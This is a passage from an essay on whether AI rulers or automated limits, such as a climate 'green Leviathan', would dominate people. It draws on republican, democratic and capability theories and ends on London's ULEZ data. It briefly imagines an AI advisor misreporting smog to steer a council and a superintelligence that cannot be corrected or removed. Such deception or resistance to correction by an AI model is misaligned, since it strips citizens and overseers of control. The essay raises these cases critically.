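The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow admits that this idea has some merit, but says that a government has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens can check its power if its reasons fail to convince them, if necessary by overthrowing it. A superintelligence would keep listening to them only as long as it chose to.

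He finds it harder to deal with an AI built so that it never wanted to act against people, and says that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks that such an AI would dominate people as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. An AI that *could not* want to harm them would preserve their freedom. He doubts that a machine with such limits would count as an agent, and doubts even more that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the machine's idea of people's interests drifted away from their own.

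Pettit's theory leaves a little more room for this last kind of AI than Sparrow suggests. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that a check inside an agent's own mind can prevent domination if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. Someone too frightened of heights to climb onto a roof can't push you off it. An AI with an engineered phobia of coercing people might not dominate them either. But if its engineers could remove the phobia, they would hold the unchecked power. If they couldn't, everyone would be stuck with the engineers' original definition of coercion.

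A superintelligence would also fail the eyeball test. Sparrow expects that people would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners to be fed. He concludes that anyone who thinks research might produce a superintelligence should reconsider doing it. Yet he also allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pet. This concession is important because it means the loss of freedom is a very serious harm that other harms could outweigh. An eco-authoritarian could accept the whole argument and reply that a ruined planet would be worse.

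### Luck's comparison with God

Philosopher Morgan Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) explains why it matters so much whether life as a pet would be bad. If the best possible outcome of a flight were a hijacking that everybody survived, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash. Similarly, if Sparrow's argument works, the odds of an AI catastrophe are irrelevant.

Luck thinks Sparrow's argument proves too much, because it applies equally to God. He has in mind a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, but may never intervene in the world. This God could still interfere in anyone's choices. Neither God's goodness nor God's willingness to listen would give people any control over God. They could not overthrow God, or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Many people, including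 some who don't believe in God, would like there to be a good God, so they need to find a mistake in the argument.

Luck suggests that it is a mistake to assume people should want to be completely free. He imagines two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps make humanity rich, decadent and afraid of losing its comforts, and humans decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops them. The second future is better all things considered, even though the AI dominates humanity.

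He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while an agent exists that could overrule them when it was right to do so. The agent would count each loss of freedom as a reason not to intervene. For example, it would let a parent scold a child slightly too harshly but would stop the parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

Luck also uses the example of parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, without claiming that adults resemble children.

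The comparison with God is a good answer to anyone who thinks domination is so bad that nothing could make up for it. A believer who would welcome God's rule can't also hold that an irremovable ruler is always a disaster. The comparison won't persuade everybody, since some people hope there is no God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel said he did in *The Last Word* (1997), and suspected that he had a "cosmic authority problem".

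The comparison is much weaker as a reason to relax about AI. God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and everyone else would have to trust that they had succeeded. People can also choose whether to build a superintelligence, but they have no say in whether God exists. The example of parents is similarly weak. Courts can take children away from violent parents, and children grow up and leave home. People would have neither remedy against a ruler that nobody could remove.

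Luck also quotes Pettit's remark that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic Pettit describes. This helps Luck's case less than it appears to, because although incorruptible machines might make excellent officials in a republic, citizens could still dismiss them.

The two futures raise a difficulty for republicans, because the aliens have an interest in freedom too. If nothing restrains humans, the aliens survive only as long as humans choose to spare them. People who will be alive in 2150 are in a similar position, since they can't vote against, resist or remove the present generation. This is probably the best republican argument for a green Leviathan. But the people of 2150 would have no more control over the AI than over their ancestors, so they would still be dominated, though perhaps more kindly.

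Luck doesn't claim that building a friendly superintelligence would be good, and he isn't particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone. His view is therefore closer to Sparrow's than it first seems. Both accept that domination might sometimes be worth it, and neither offers a way to tell beforehand whether a particular AI deserves that much trust.

### Is anyone free from domination?

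If unchecked power is enough to make people unfree, perhaps nobody has ever been free. Simpson argues that this follows from Pettit's own account. On that account, the state protects each citizen from her neighbours, and the citizens protect her from the state because they can join together to resist it. But their ability to join together also allows them to act against her.

Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters. Any two of them could overpower him, but none could do it alone. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, because he does what he wants only with their joint permission. Everyone who lives in a society is in much the same position, including kings and generals.

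Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject this argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Pettit restates the answer in his recent paper by distinguishing between an agent that can interfere and the mere possibility that such an agent will come to exist. Hostile racists in a café are an agent with power over you if each knows that the others would back him up in throwing you out, whereas a crowd of strangers who have never thought of attacking you is not yet such an agent.

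This argument works well for crowds of strangers but less well for the three masters, who would need only a short conversation to become dangerous. Whichever side is right, the argument offers little reassurance about AI, because a superintelligence would already be a single agent and would not need to persuade anyone else.

Even if some domination is unavoidable, people have good reason to want power divided. Suppose each master has a one in ten chance of turning cruel this year, independently of the others. A slave with one master then faces a 10 per cent risk of cruel treatment. If the slave has three masters, and at least two must turn cruel before he is mistreated, the risk is only 2.8 per cent. For Pettit, the lower risk doesn't make the slave free, but it is still worth having. Three copies of the same AI would offer much less protection than three human masters, because whatever made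 one copy cruel would probably make the others cruel too.

Simpson concludes that free people have to rely on each other's civic virtue. Among neighbours this reliance is mutual, since each is vulnerable to the others, but a superintelligence would not be vulnerable to the people who relied on it.

### Existing algorithms and the people behind them

Some philosophers doubt that a machine can dominate people. According to Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that automated government could reduce domination. They say that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less room for discretion and are not swayed by hunger, mood or pride. A farmer who needs a diesel permit, for example, would not have to win an official's favour to get one.

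In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that people really object to ranking below another human being, and that it makes no sense to say that a person ranks below an organisation. Presumably the same is true of a machine. An AI ruler might then be less humiliating than a king, though people could still rank below whoever controlled the AI.

In Pettit's theory, a master does not have to be an individual person. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably achieves a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. His examples are groups, such as a local council and a team of lifeguards, but an AI that lowers a speed limit whenever it forecasts smog seems to fit the description too. He adds that an agent has to be aware of its power in order to dominate, which is harder to establish for software.

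Whether the software itself can dominate anyone often doesn't matter, because people build and run it. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the developers and operators of AI systems dominate those affected by them. She traces their power to three sources: they make the important decisions, nobody can fully explain what some systems do, and existing social structures make it hard for users to challenge them. Explaining the software more clearly would therefore not be enough, because a patient who learns why a hospital's AI refused her treatment may still have nobody to complain to. Sparks and Jayaram partly agree, warning that a bank's lending algorithm may simply pass on its creators' will unless customers can challenge its decisions.

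Hamilton argues that social media and advertising algorithms already dominate people. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise for his partner. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what an algorithm might do. Hamilton admits the stakes are low, and by Pettit's standard they may be too low to count as domination, because keeping a ring secret is hardly a basic liberty and the man easily protected himself.

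Hamilton's political examples are more convincing. Before a 2023 election in Turkey, the social network X censored some content at the government's demand. Turkish voters had no say in the foreign company's decision, which affected what they could tell each other before they voted. They couldn't have escaped its effects by deleting their accounts, because what other people read there would still have influenced who governed them.

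Some companies now let users hide certain posts or refuse to be tracked. Hamilton welcomes these options as a form of "antipower", or power that people can use against those who have power over them. But the company can usually remove these options, so users enjoy them by its permission, much as the Roman slave enjoyed his liberties. Hamilton rightly gives more weight to political institutions that could hold companies accountable. These include international institutions, because many of the companies are too large and too mobile for a single country to control.

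### Rulers whose reasoning nobody can follow

Republicans usually recommend reforming a dominating institution. A legislature can narrow the institution's powers, replace its officials or allow people to appeal its decisions. Rost argues that this approach fails with a superintelligence, because the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, which such reforms would not close.

Non-domination is one of the six requirements against which he tests a superintelligence. He tries each of them out on an existing institution first.

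| Requirement | Question it asks | Existing institution | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its power to the people it governs? | Software that advises judges on sentencing | Fails, and better institutions would not be enough |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face penalties? | Central banks | In doubt until people can interpret its reasoning |
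| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, appointed for six months | In doubt, because the technical problem is unsolved |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Fails, and better institutions would not be enough |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where more local bodies cannot? | National parliaments' checks on EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
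| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Fails, but better institutions might help |

The framework distinguishes between reasoning that people aren't allowed to see and reasoning that they could never follow. Courts in Wisconsin use a program called COMPAS to predict whether an offender will commit further crimes. Its developer keeps its workings secret, but it is a fairly simple statistical model that people could understand if they were allowed to look. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges consult it if they were warned about its limitations and did not let it determine the sentence. Rost thinks that publication and better tools could in principle solve this kind of problem. They would not help if a superintelligence used ideas that no human could grasp, because citizens could read every step and still be unable to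 say what was wrong with the reasoning.

He also argues that a legal right to overrule the AI is worth little if nobody can exercise it in practice. Suppose parliament may switch off an AI that runs the electricity grid, but after twenty years no engineer remembers how to run the grid without it. Members of parliament would have to choose between obeying the AI and causing a blackout, so their power to switch it off would hardly constrain it.

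A framework taken from democratic theory might have been bound to reject such a ruler. Rost answers that it gives existing institutions mixed results, which a rigged test would not do. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but its verdict on superintelligence is less surprising because he assumes from the start that humans could not understand much of the system's reasoning.

That assumption may not hold for every decision. Even if only a superhuman mind could design a bus timetable that halved a city's fuel use, passengers would soon notice whether the buses were running.

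### What the objection rules out

The domination objection rules out an AI rule-maker that people cannot in practice overrule. It therefore rules out the green Leviathan, even if the AI's climate policy were excellent and everyone were content. Someone who still wanted such a ruler would have to argue, as Luck does, that the domination was worth it.

An AI rule-maker with a narrow task could be acceptable if the legislature could take the task back, as it can with a central bank. The danger is that the task grows. Rost describes how a legislature might hand over more and more because the AI had done well, or let it exceed its powers in a crisis and approve this afterwards. Boundaries between subjects are also vague. An AI in charge of emissions could plausibly ask for control of farming and then trade, since both affect emissions.

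An AI enforcer may dominate people less than a human one would, because it can replace an official's discretion with a fixed rule. That advantage disappears if an operator can change the rule or stop a car without anyone else's consent, so courts and legislators would have to control when the operator may do either.

On Pettit's account, an AI that only gives advice can still dominate people, because misrepresenting an option counts as interference. If a city council relies on an AI for all its information about air quality, the AI or its owner could get the council to close the ring road by reporting smog that isn't there. A few independent sensors would take away most of that power.

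## The democratic view: limits that people make and can undo

A council could use independent sensors to check whether there is smog, but not to decide how much smog justifies closing the ring road. On the democratic view, the people who will have to take the longer route should make that decision. This view also holds that people can live under strict limits and still be free, as long as they help make those limits and can later undo them.

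Coeckelbergh reaches a version of the democratic view by rejecting an apparent forced choice between laissez-faire, which lets the climate get worse, and green authoritarianism, which destroys freedom. One alternative is to compromise, as he thinks many European countries already try to do by combining personal freedom with heavy regulation, and the other is to rethink what freedom is.

### Freedom as capability

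Coeckelbergh starts from Sen and Nussbaum's idea of positive freedom, which depends on a person's capabilities, or real opportunities. Suppose a farmer is allowed to grow maize but can't because the rains have failed four years in a row. A cap on emissions in distant cities can protect his freedom in this sense, even though it restricts drivers there.

A government that thought this way would consider how a limit changes what everyone can do, as well as how much it interferes with drivers. Coeckelbergh wants people to negotiate the distribution of capabilities democratically. Taking part in politics is itself a capability, so a green Leviathan that gave its subjects food, health and a stable climate would still leave them less than fully free. He also borrows the political theorist Hannah Arendt's idea that people make a common world together, which makes working out the limits part of being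 free and not just a condition for it.

His proposal is more a direction than a plan, since he asks how anyone could organise democracy for the whole planet but does not answer. He points out that many countries are not democratic and that people without clean water may not put the climate first. He also asks whether animals and the natural environment belong to the political community. Including them would make negotiation even harder.

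### Berlin's warning

Berlin distrusted this kind of redefinition. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* he insisted that "liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness or justice or culture". If a rich man gives up some freedom so that others can eat, the result may be more just, and Berlin thought such sacrifices were sometimes right. But the man is still less free, and calling the outcome greater freedom hides his loss.

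He also thought the redefinition had a dangerous history. Once philosophers had divided a person into a higher self that ought to rule and a lower self that ought to obey, a party, a church or a state could claim to speak for the higher self, and could force people to do things while telling them it was setting them free. Someone could easily use the same argument to defend an AI that locks people's cars to protect the environment. They could say that people's real selves want to flourish, that nobody can flourish on a ruined planet, and that the AI knows what the planet needs, so it frees people by locking their cars.

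The capability approach avoids part of this problem. Whether the farmer can grow maize depends on the rain, which can be checked without any claim about his higher self. The approach also values having an option, whether or not the person takes it. Sen compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. A government that forced everyone to live healthily would therefore fail by the approach's standard.

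The capability approach is hard to apply when someone has to weigh one capability against another. Nussbaum has published a list of ten central capabilities, while Sen has refused to fix a list and wants societies to argue about what belongs on it. An AI that scored policies this way would need both a list and a set of weights, and some choice of weights would make almost any ban count as a gain in freedom.

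The best protection is to record the freedoms people gain separately from the freedoms people lose. If a town closes a street to through traffic, forty children can cycle to school, and two hundred drivers' journeys take four minutes longer. The town has taken a freedom from the drivers and given one to the children, a description Isaiah Berlin could accept.

But he would not have accepted that a vote makes the restriction disappear. Democracy settles his question "Who governs me?", but a parliament can still interfere with people far more than a tolerant king does. The drivers lose four minutes whether a town meeting or a monarch closed the street. If democratic control adds anything, it must be that the drivers share the power that restricts them and can try to get the street reopened. This claim is more modest than Coeckelbergh's but easier to defend. It holds only if people can share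 control of the system that restricts them, which is doubtful for some kinds of software.

### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that people could lose this control gradually, without any machine seizing power. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind public decisions, and so shape how people can take part in them. A tax office's software, for example, might at first look for suspicious returns only when an inspector asks. Later it might search constantly and issue summonses that an official can still stop. Eventually it might act with no official involved.

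He models his argument on Estlund's objection to rule by experts. His premises are that legitimate public decisions must leave room for people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces that room. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if it improves the results.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is a free shelf. The workers know that this saves space, but they cannot find anything without directions from the software. He thinks citizens should not be in the same position with the state. If a program identifies likely tax evaders, taxpayers have to be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses, not just know what it does.

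He says this is hard to arrange because companies and government agencies keep their code secret, machine learning produces rules that even the programmers often cannot explain, and each program depends on many others. But he does not want to dismantle these systems, because they can catch tax evaders and help power grids use more renewable energy.

He finds no easy fix either. If the law requires human review, either nobody can follow the program, or only a few specialists can and they end up in charge. Giving every citizen an AI assistant might not help, because people could defer to it. In chess teams that paired a human with a computer, top players could even be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often.

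In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) doubts that opacity is the real problem with rule by algorithms. Volkov argues that opaque government can lose its legitimacy only because opacity leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards people use to judge human rulers apply less forcefully to algorithms. Critics of algocracy therefore need a new argument.

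If an official cuts your petrol ration and refuses to say why, she wrongs you, because she owes you a reason. A program that cuts the ration doesn't owe you one, any more than a thermostat does, but the person or institution that put it in charge of petrol still owes you a reason.

A Dutch court made a similar ruling in 2020 on SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag possible benefit fraud. It ruled against the state because the law behind SyRI did not make the system open enough to checking. Solicitors Journal's *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability* uses the case to show how judges struggle to review a decision when its reasons are hidden in proprietary code.

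Volkov's point is strongest against an AI that no person is responsible for, because nobody would owe anyone an explanation. But most people would see that as a reason not to install the AI.

### A city where nobody can break the rules

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses "the Algorithmic City" to mean the network of human relationships that run through software, such as social media, online shops and chatbots. Whoever runs the software has power over those relationships. In an argument that does not depend on opacity alone, Lazar asks what they use this power for, how they use it, and whether they have any right to it.

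Good answers to the first two questions do not settle the third. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, often decides reasonably and follows careful procedures. But Lazar thinks the board has no right to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally. Only the community subject to a power can authorise it, and must do so democratically.

He then imagines a virtual city called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time. The software makes it impossible to hit anyone, steal, or send a message the designers disallow. The city needs no police or punishments, and nobody can be said to obey the rules, because nobody could do otherwise. Its inhabitants could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. A speed limiter with no override raises the same question on a smaller scale.

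Ordinary law has two virtues that its makers never had to plan. People can break it, and governments have to publish it because it works only if people know about it. Lazar calls these "accidental virtues" and compares them to the fairness of insurance. As long as insurers cannot predict who will be unlucky, the lucky have to share the cost. Once genetic tests let insurers predict this, that fairness disappears unless somebody deliberately restores it.

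A speed limiter works just as well on a driver who has never heard of the rule. It also prevents a father from speeding to hospital with his choking son, whereas under an ordinary speed limit he could have driven faster and explained himself to a judge. A thousand protesters can't defy the limit together to show that they think it is absurd. Lazar adds that when people could resist a government and choose not to, they show at least some minimal endorsement of it, which they can't show by complying when they have no choice.

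He does not conclude that such limits are always wrong, but he thinks governments have to deliberately build in what law used to provide automatically. He wants people to help make the rules, see how they work, be treated consistently, hold those in charge to account, and be able to resist if everything else fails.

### The assistant that won't buy meat

Lazar also argues that developers govern their users when they align a chatbot, which means training it to act on chosen values. Alignment controls users who want the model to do something else, although developers usually describe it as controlling the model. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish documents that make the chosen values much easier to see, though each company still has the final say over its own.

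In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask when an AI's restrictions amount to coercion. One example is a personal assistant whose built-in constraints make it refuse to buy meat. It refuses without giving the user orders or claiming authority, just as a self-driving car might refuse to exceed a certain speed without telling its passenger to slow down. If anyone is coercing the user, it is mainly whoever set the constraints, with the AI only as their means. Steingrüber and Baum compare this to an abusive partner who limits what someone can do with her bank account.

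Whether the developer coerces her depends on what else she can do. If she can easily go to a butcher or switch to a different assistant, the developer coerces her no more than a supermarket does by selling only vegan food. But if this assistant has become the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, and is very hard to avoid, the developer may well be coercing her.

Keeping several assistants with different values on the market therefore seems an easy way to avoid coercion. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this could work even if experts chose each assistant's values without a vote.

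However, switching assistants defeats the purpose of a limit meant to serve a collective good. Suppose four assistants each serve a quarter of a country's shoppers, and one stops ordering beef. Its beef eaters move to the other three, and beef sales hardly fall. The limit reduces emissions substantially only if all four adopt it, and then no assistant will order beef for these shoppers. A limit strong enough to solve the kind of problem that Schelling's whaling quota addresses will therefore usually be coercive, and somebody has to justify it.

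Steingrüber and Baum raise two difficulties with using a vote to justify an AI's restrictions. People may reasonably reject the voting rules, so those rules must be justified before a vote can justify the restrictions. People with very different values may also agree on too little to guide an AI. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing any one AI, or several with the same values, from becoming unavoidable.

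The first difficulty applies to every government, and democracies live with it by letting people change the voting rules too. The second is less serious for an emissions cap than for a complete set of values, because a country can set a cap without agreeing on the ethics of meat, as long as it accepts a way of setting the cap and changing it later.

### Four conditions for a legitimate limit

Taken together, these arguments suggest four conditions that a limit should meet.

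| Condition | What it requires | A speed limiter that fails the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Those who impose the limit explain its purpose and basis in terms that the people it binds can examine | The only explanation is that the model found 43 kilometres an hour to be best |
| Human authorship | People who answer to the public decide what the limit is for and how to share its burdens | The AI decides how many deaths a faster journey is worth |
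| Contestability | Anyone it affects can complain to someone independent who can change the outcome | Complaints go back to the same program |
| Revocability | The people it binds can repeal it and manage without it | Parliament may switch it off, but then no car will start |

Giving useful reasons is difficult. A driver might be told that the system would have let him onto the ring road if his car had been electric. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. He learns how to get through next time, but not whether the rule is fair. Publishing the code doesn't help him either if he can't read it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both approaches create problematic relationships of dependence, although their supporters promise to empower people. She thinks explanations should instead help the public scrutinise those in power. Such an explanation might name the officials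 who chose the smog threshold and set out the evidence they had.

Germany sets a demanding standard for human authorship of limits. As Engel explains, its constitutional law requires a statute for any interference with freedom or property. The officials who exercise state power must also owe their positions to a government that parliament chose. Exceptions, such as giving power to a private body with superior expertise, need an explicit justification. An AI could calculate quotas under such a statute, but the legislators could not claim that the AI had imposed the limit.

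Pettit also requires contestability, which protects people whom a sensible general rule treats badly. A night nurse, for example, may live where no bus runs at four in the morning, and someone must be able to exempt her.

In a democracy, people must be able to remove their rulers as well as their rules. Engel notes that a democratic government has to remain open to change, including the ruling party losing the next election. A country whose electricity grid depended on an AI could make its engineers run the grid without the AI for a week every year, so that the country would still be able to use its right to repeal.

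A limit can meet all four conditions and still be foolish. The conditions determine whether those who impose the limit have the right to do so, not whether it is wise. A town, for example, has the right to set a speed limit that turns out to be too low.

### The outvoted minority

Suppose 60 per cent of a country votes for a petrol ration and 40 per cent votes against it. The losers have not agreed to the ration, but Lazar claims that democratic authorisation gives people less cause for complaint against those who govern them, even when the government makes a mistake. The losers had an equal vote, they can demand reasons and appeal, and they may win next time.

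The value of being able to undo a limit depends on whether the majority changes. If ten votes each split the country 60 to 40, and each divides people independently of the others, only about one person in 10,000 will lose all ten. If the same rural 40 per cent is always on the losing side, four in ten people will lose all ten, and in practice they will be unable to undo the limits they oppose.

An AI with detailed records could make this worse. A majority might use it to design a ration that requires no cuts from most of its own supporters and nearly all the cuts from the other side. An ordinary petrol tax can't be targeted that precisely, because everyone who buys petrol pays it. So the more finely an AI can tailor a limit, the more important it is that the same published formula applies to everyone and that courts protect some freedoms from any majority. If a limit still burdens some people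 much more than others, those who gain from it can compensate them, as the lawn owners could pay the farmer who needed the water.

### People who are not yet born

The four conditions protect the people whom a limit binds. A cap on today's emissions is partly for people who will be born in 2080, but they cannot vote for it or appeal if parliament repeals it. Revocability can even harm them, because parliament can repeal a cap quickly, while the carbon that people emit afterwards will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

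In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the future some weight but left the decision to elected politicians. Several young people were among those who had challenged the country's 2019 climate law, which set detailed targets only up to 2030. The court held that the law let the country use up so much of its remaining carbon budget by 2030 that later cuts might have to restrict almost every kind of freedom. It told the legislature to set out how emissions would fall after 2030.

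These complainants were already alive, so the ruling did not give unborn people a say. But it treated unlimited current emissions as a threat to future freedom, and even Berlin could have accepted that argument for limits.

An AI guardian might represent future people more reliably than politicians do, but those people would have to live with its guesses about what they would want. Thomas Jefferson raised a similar worry about laws in a 1789 letter, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that time.

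A climate policy that lapsed every 19 years would make it hard to plan ahead. A compulsory review would be better, because the policy would remain in force unless the new generation voted to change it.

### Votes that nobody can take back

Sometimes voters have good reason to make a limit hard to undo. They may support a carbon cap in a calm year but expect to abandon it as soon as petrol prices rise. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses had a similar problem with the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go. Philosophers call such an arrangement a Ulysses contract.

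The crew overrode what Ulysses wanted at the time, yet most people think they respected him. This is partly because he knew what the danger was, the ropes held him only while the ship passed the island, and his own crew would untie him afterwards. A country can copy most of these terms. For example, it could require two parliamentary votes, with an election in between, to loosen the cap. The cap would then stay in place through one expensive winter, but people could still loosen it if their change of mind lasted.

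In *On Liberty*, Mill discussed a much more extreme commitment, that of a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought the law should not enforce the sale, because the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Society normally leaves people's choices alone out of respect for their freedom, but this choice would end the man's freedom to make any others.

He gave a more practical reason in *Principles of Political Economy*. People know their own interests from experience, but someone who decides irrevocably what will be best for him in the distant future doesn't yet have that experience.

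The philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed, saying in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. After all, adults may do other things they can never undo, such as donating a kidney.

If a country voted by 60 per cent to 40 to install an AI ruler that nobody could ever remove, even Nozick's view would not support it, because the majority would be giving away the other 40 per cent's freedom as well as their own. A unanimous vote would avoid that problem at first, but people born later would have had no vote, and after a century they would be almost the whole population. Mill's practical reason would also be unusually strong here, because no voter would have lived under such a ruler before.

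A defender of the vote could point out that democracies already make some commitments permanent. Germany's constitution protects certain principles from amendment, including human dignity and democracy. But these clauses leave future voters in charge of almost everything else. Like a law against selling oneself into slavery, they limit choice mainly to stop people from permanently giving up their freedom.

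Consent therefore cannot justify an irrevocable AI ruler. It can justify a strict limit, even one that voters deliberately made hard to repeal, if the people living under it always have a realistic way to lift it. Anyone who still wants a permanent ruler has to argue from necessity, as Mittiga does for emergency powers, and show that no authority that people can remove could prevent the same disaster.

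## Do automated limits work, and do they stay within bounds?

People who can lift a limit still need to know whether it works and whether its operators are using it for something else. Supporters of limits tend to assume they prevent the harm, while critics tend to assume they fail or spread beyond their original purpose. Four existing automated systems, which restrict driving, home cooling and video games, provide some evidence on both assumptions.

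| System | Who set the limit | What the machines do | What someone who objects can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| London's Ultra Low Emission Zone | The elected Mayor of London | Cameras read number plates and identify vehicles that owe a charge | Pay, switch to a cleaner vehicle or appeal against a fine |
| Xcel Energy's thermostat programme in Colorado | The utility, through terms that customers accepted | Software changes the thermostat setting from a distance | Override it on most days, but not in a declared emergency |
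| Intelligent speed assistance in new EU cars | The European Parliament and the member states' governments | The car detects the speed limit and warns the driver or holds back the engine | Press harder on the accelerator |
| China's limits on gaming by minors | A central government agency | Games check players' identities, sometimes by scanning faces, and shut minors out | Nothing legal, though some borrow an adult's account |

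In all four systems, people chose the purpose and set the limit, and fairly simple software applies it. The systems can therefore show how people respond to limits that machines enforce, and what the people in charge do with such a system once they have it, but they can't show whether an AI would choose sensible limits.

### London's charge on older vehicles

The Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) began in central London in 2019. Mayor Sadiq Khan extended it to inner London in 2021 and to the whole city of nine million people in August 2023. Drivers of older, more polluting vehicles pay £12.50 a day or face a fine of £180, according to The Progress Playbook's *In numbers how London’s low emission zones have improved air quality* (2025). Anyone who pays the charge may keep driving an old diesel.

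Most drivers have avoided the charge by using cleaner vehicles. The Greater London Authority's *London-wide Ultra Low Emission Zone* (2025) reports that 96.7 per cent of the vehicles covered by the rules met the standard in September 2024, compared with 39 per cent in February 2017. It estimates that roadside levels of nitrogen dioxide, an exhaust gas that harms the lungs, were 27 per cent lower in 2024 than they would have been without the zone. But the last expansion alone lowered average roadside levels in outer London by at most 4.8 per cent in its first year.

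These estimates compare London with a modelled London that has no zone. Six outside experts reviewed the method, but the authorities that run the scheme did most of the analysis, so an independent check is useful. According to the authorities' own figures, average nitrogen dioxide fell from 44 to 22 micrograms per cubic metre in outer London between 2017 and 2024, and from 32 to 21 in the rest of England, where most drivers faced no such charge. If outer London had improved only as fast as the rest of England, its level would have ended at about 29. The actual level was 24 per cent lower, which matches the official estimate of the zone's effect on roadsides there. The match is partly luck, because London also bought cleaner buses, but it suggests that the official figure is at least plausible.

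Other researchers have reached very different figures. Liang Ma, Daniel Graham and Marc Stettler (2021), of Imperial College London, estimated that the launch of the central zone in 2019 reduced nitrogen dioxide by less than 3 per cent. A later University of Birmingham study, *Further improvement in London’s air quality demands more*, put the reduction in central London in the first three months at 19.6 per cent beside roads and 8.2 per cent away from them.

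One difficulty is deciding when the zone began to have an effect. Suppose a plumber hears in 2018 that the charge is coming and buys a cleaner van that winter. The zone has then improved the air before it opens. A study that looks for a sudden drop in pollution on the launch date will miss that improvement, while one that credits the zone with every cleaner van will include vans that would have been replaced anyway. Chris Griffiths, a professor of primary care who commented on the Birmingham study for the Science Media Centre, thinks most studies underestimate the zone's impact because they leave out people who acted early.

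*London’s ULEZ cuts pollution, but challenges remain* (Eichler, 2025) reports that the Birmingham researchers detected no significant further fall in pollution after the 2023 expansion. The University of Birmingham's *London’s ULEZ cut air pollution* attributes this to drivers who had complied in advance. By June 2023, two months before the expansion, 91.6 per cent of vehicles across London already met the standard, so the charge could affect only the other 8.4 per cent. Opponents told BBC News in *Cleaner air for Londoners after Ulez* that the improvement would have happened anyway as drivers responded to the existing inner zone. If so, that is an argument against the last expansion, but it also means that the earlier zone worked.

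There is also some evidence that people's health improved. One study compared children's lung growth in London and Luton, a town to the north. newmobility.news' *London’s ULEZ clears the air and children’s lungs show the difference* (2026) reports that lung function improved in both places but faster in London, and that London's children had caught up within four years. In Imperial College London's *London’s ULEZ and T-charge linked to reductions in emergency hospital admissions* (2026), researchers used outer London for comparison and linked the central zone and an earlier charge on polluting vehicles to fewer emergency admissions. They urge caution because so many things affect people's health.

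The Greater London Authority's *Mayor hails huge success of landmark ULEZ and bold clean air policies* (2026) announced that estimated deaths associated with air pollution fell by about 40 per cent between 2019 and 2024. This more dramatic claim warrants more caution, because the analysis covers the effect of all the improvement in London's air, whatever caused it. Eichler's *London air pollution deaths fall 40% since ULEZ launch* (2026) also notes that the Mayor commissioned the analysis. Even if the estimate is right, we cannot credit the whole reduction to the Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ).

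Over six years, the zone reduced London's carbon dioxide emissions by an estimated 2 per cent. This is the smallest of the official figures, but it may be the most relevant to a green Leviathan. A fairly old petrol car can meet the standard and still emit plenty of carbon dioxide, so drivers could comply without doing much for the climate. The charge reduced the pollutants it targeted, but a ruler who wanted to protect the climate would have needed a different rule.

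Opponents protested in the streets, several councils sued and lost, and the Metropolitan Police recorded almost 1,000 reports of stolen or damaged ULEZ cameras between April and October 2023. Yet the share of vehicles meeting the standard kept rising, so a limit can work even when a minority violently rejects it. Londoners also had a chance to reverse the expansion in May 2024, but they re-elected Khan over a main opponent who promised to scrap it.

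### Thermostats that customers could not turn down

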